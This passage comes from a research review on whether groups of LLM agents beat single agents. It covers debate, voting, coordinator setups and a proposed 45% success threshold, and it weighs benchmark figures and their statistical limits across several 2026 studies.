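| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (coordinator) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

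Relative to single agents, groups ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on planning. Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, groups did about as well as single agents.

Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to how well each task divides. A financial question may need news reports, company filings and an assessment of a firm's operations. Three agents can research these separately, while one agent tends to search them in turn and cover each less thoroughly. In the Minecraft task, making a wall requires looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall, in that order. A coordinator that assigns one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory creates extra messages about things a single agent can see at once.

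Most of the gain on the financial task came without communication. Agents working independently reached about 55%, and adding a coordinator raised this by about 8 points. The study also had no voting baseline, because its independent arrangement joined the agents' outputs without counting votes. Its results are therefore better evidence about dividing up work than about whether debate beats self-consistency.

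On the software tasks, the single agent and the groups could all use an outside check by running tests on their code, and none of the groups did better than the single agent.

#### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also found that groups improve less on a single agent's results as that agent gets better. They estimate that extra agents stop helping once one agent alone succeeds on about 45% of tasks. On the two coding benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether the best group would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

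The 45% threshold is less certain than that record suggests. Each of the 16 combinations used only 20 tasks, with margins of error of around 20 points. The statistical term that produces the threshold is no longer significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks. A low starting score also does not guarantee a gain. Groups barely helped on command-line tasks, even though the single agent completed only 34.4% of them.

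*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's policy and changes records in a database. It compared one agent with a group of three copies, in which a coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent ran the database and a third advised on policy. Both handled the same tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, in about 7,950 conversations altogether.

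The group scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average across the 12 combinations of model and company in the main analysis. The rule predicted a gain in the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the group scored 19.3% against the single agent's 32.7% in one and 12.0% against 34.0% in the other. Some of the losses occurred because the groups often reached a limit on generated tokens. Without the limit, the group at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens.

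Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence against groups in general. First, the coordinator could not see the definitions of the tools that its database agent used, and only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. A repair raised this to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but the main experiment was not rerun with it. Second, the result depended on which model played the customer. In one combination near the 45% mark, the group tied with the single agent when GPT-5.2 played the customer and won by 10 points when GPT-4.1 did.

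Yang and Shi also warn that luck can distort tests of whether gains shrink as agents improve. If a single agent scores well by luck, its baseline rises and the group's apparent gain falls, so gains can seem to shrink with ability even when they don't. To avoid this, they measured each model's ability on the other two companies' tasks. With that measure, their data were too noisy to show whether the gain depended on ability.

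Web research may suit groups better because agents can bring back facts the others do not have. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of Qwen3.5-35B searched the web for hard-to-find answers and shared their findings through a common store. The agents' average accuracy rose as the group grew to about five, then levelled off. Each agent also made fewer searches because it could build on what the others had found. The experiment did not hold the group's total computation constant, so one agent with a longer search might have achieved part of the gain.

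### Debating only the uncertain questions

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a program could save tokens and avoid harm by starting a debate only where it is likely to help. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) measured the potential gain in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on 300 questions that require linking several facts. Each model answered with a greedy single pass, a three-sample vote, and a debate between two agents with a moderator.

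With Llama, the vote scored 40.3% and the debate 43.7%. A selector that picked a method with the right answer whenever one existed would have reached 57.7%, 14 points above the best single method. The figure for Ministral was almost the same.

In practice, a program has to choose a method without knowing the correct answer. The best rule Hu and colleagues found was to debate only when all three samples gave different answers. It beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant.

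| First three samples | Questions | Errors of the vote that debate corrected | Right votes that debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all the samples differ, debate is fairly safe because few of the voted answers are right to begin with. But 31 of the 47 corrections came on questions where at least two samples agreed, and the rule never sends those to debate. Sending all of them would not help, because debate spoiled slightly more of those answers than it corrected. Asking the model to criticise its own answer did not help to identify which answers debate would correct and which it would spoil. Llama recommended a change on all 127 questions where its samples agreed, possibly because of how the prompt was worded.

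*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a different signal. One agent, the leader, answers first, and only the leader can revise the answer. If the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens of its final answer, the program stops. Otherwise it adds a second agent to challenge the answer, then if necessary a third to support the leader's revision, and sometimes an expert.

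On MATH-500 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the four methods compared as follows.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Seven-sample vote | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate on every question | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Selective discussion | 87.2% | 1,100 |

Selective discussion scored slightly higher than the ordinary vote while using about a fifth of the tokens. Running the whole procedure five times and voting on the results used 5,400 tokens, nearly the same as the ordinary vote, and scored 88.0%, which was 1.6 points higher.

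These gains may come more from the selection than from the discussion. Yoa and colleagues did not test a program that responds to low confidence by drawing more samples or having the same agent try again. Some scores are also odd. GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0% on MATH-500 but 79.8% on a set of only the hardest MATH problems, which suggests a fault in how the program extracted or marked the answers.

Confident mistakes are a problem here too, because they would never reach a second agent. Across both models, 14.5% of the MATH-500 answers in which every token had a probability of at least 0.99 were wrong.

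A program can also use disagreement between different models to decide whether to continue past their first answers. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two agents answer, and the program returns their answer if they agree. If they disagree, they debate. If the debate reaches a deadlock or the agents swap answers, the program summarises the debate and calls more agents to vote. Two different models may share fewer mistakes than two samples from one model, but if both give the same wrong answer at the start, the program still returns it.

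### Do the results carry over to current reasoning models?

Much of the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which still make enough mistakes on the usual benchmarks for debate to correct. The results may not apply to models that can follow and criticise a longer argument.

Parameter count is a poor guide to which models benefit from debate. In the *L-MAD* tests on Japanese law, debate helped Qwen3-8B but not Qwen3-32B, and it hurt Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which scored 80.9% with a single answer and at best 88.5% with debate. Qwen3-32B already scored 89.2% with a single answer. Debate may help only when agents are good enough to recognise a better argument but still make enough mistakes to leave room for improvement. These tests can't establish that, because they covered only four models and used a weak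 voting baseline.

Ferreira and colleagues found one hint that stronger models might make better use of variety. The personas that lowered accuracy overall did less harm to the more capable models. With the largest, Llama 4 Scout, debates among agents with very different personas beat a vote by 4 points on MMLU and 2 on CommonsenseQA, but this result comes from one model and 100 questions per benchmark.

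When models are trained to reason at length, other agents usually see only their final answer and a short explanation, so they may have little to check. Long reasoning can also fill the context window. Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on GPQA in one of Ferreira and colleagues' runs with a window of 16,000 tokens and 82% with 131,000. Overall, the most effective method in their experiments was to have each agent reason at length separately and then take a vote.

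Kim and colleagues tested the strongest models in these comparisons, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capable models still gained from working in groups when the task divided well. On financial analysis, adding a coordinator and other agents raised the average score for OpenAI's three models from 46.5% to 79%. Mixing strong and weak models helped little. In 13 mixed groups on web research, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points below groups made up only of the stronger model, while peer debates gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

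Developers' own accounts also focus more on dividing work among agents than on debate. Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, cite Anthropic's figure that agents use 15 times more tokens. Yang and Shi describe industry reports of large gains when one agent directs several others. They add that researchers seldom compare such gains with those of a single agent on the same budget, so readers cannot tell from the reports how much of the improvement comes from coordination.

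GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger models. If Kim and colleagues are right that groups gain less as a single agent improves, discussion should add less on tasks that newer models do well. But their rule depends on how often an agent succeeds at a particular task, not on how advanced the model is. A newer model could still benefit from working in a group on a much harder task that it usually fails, provided the work divides into parts.
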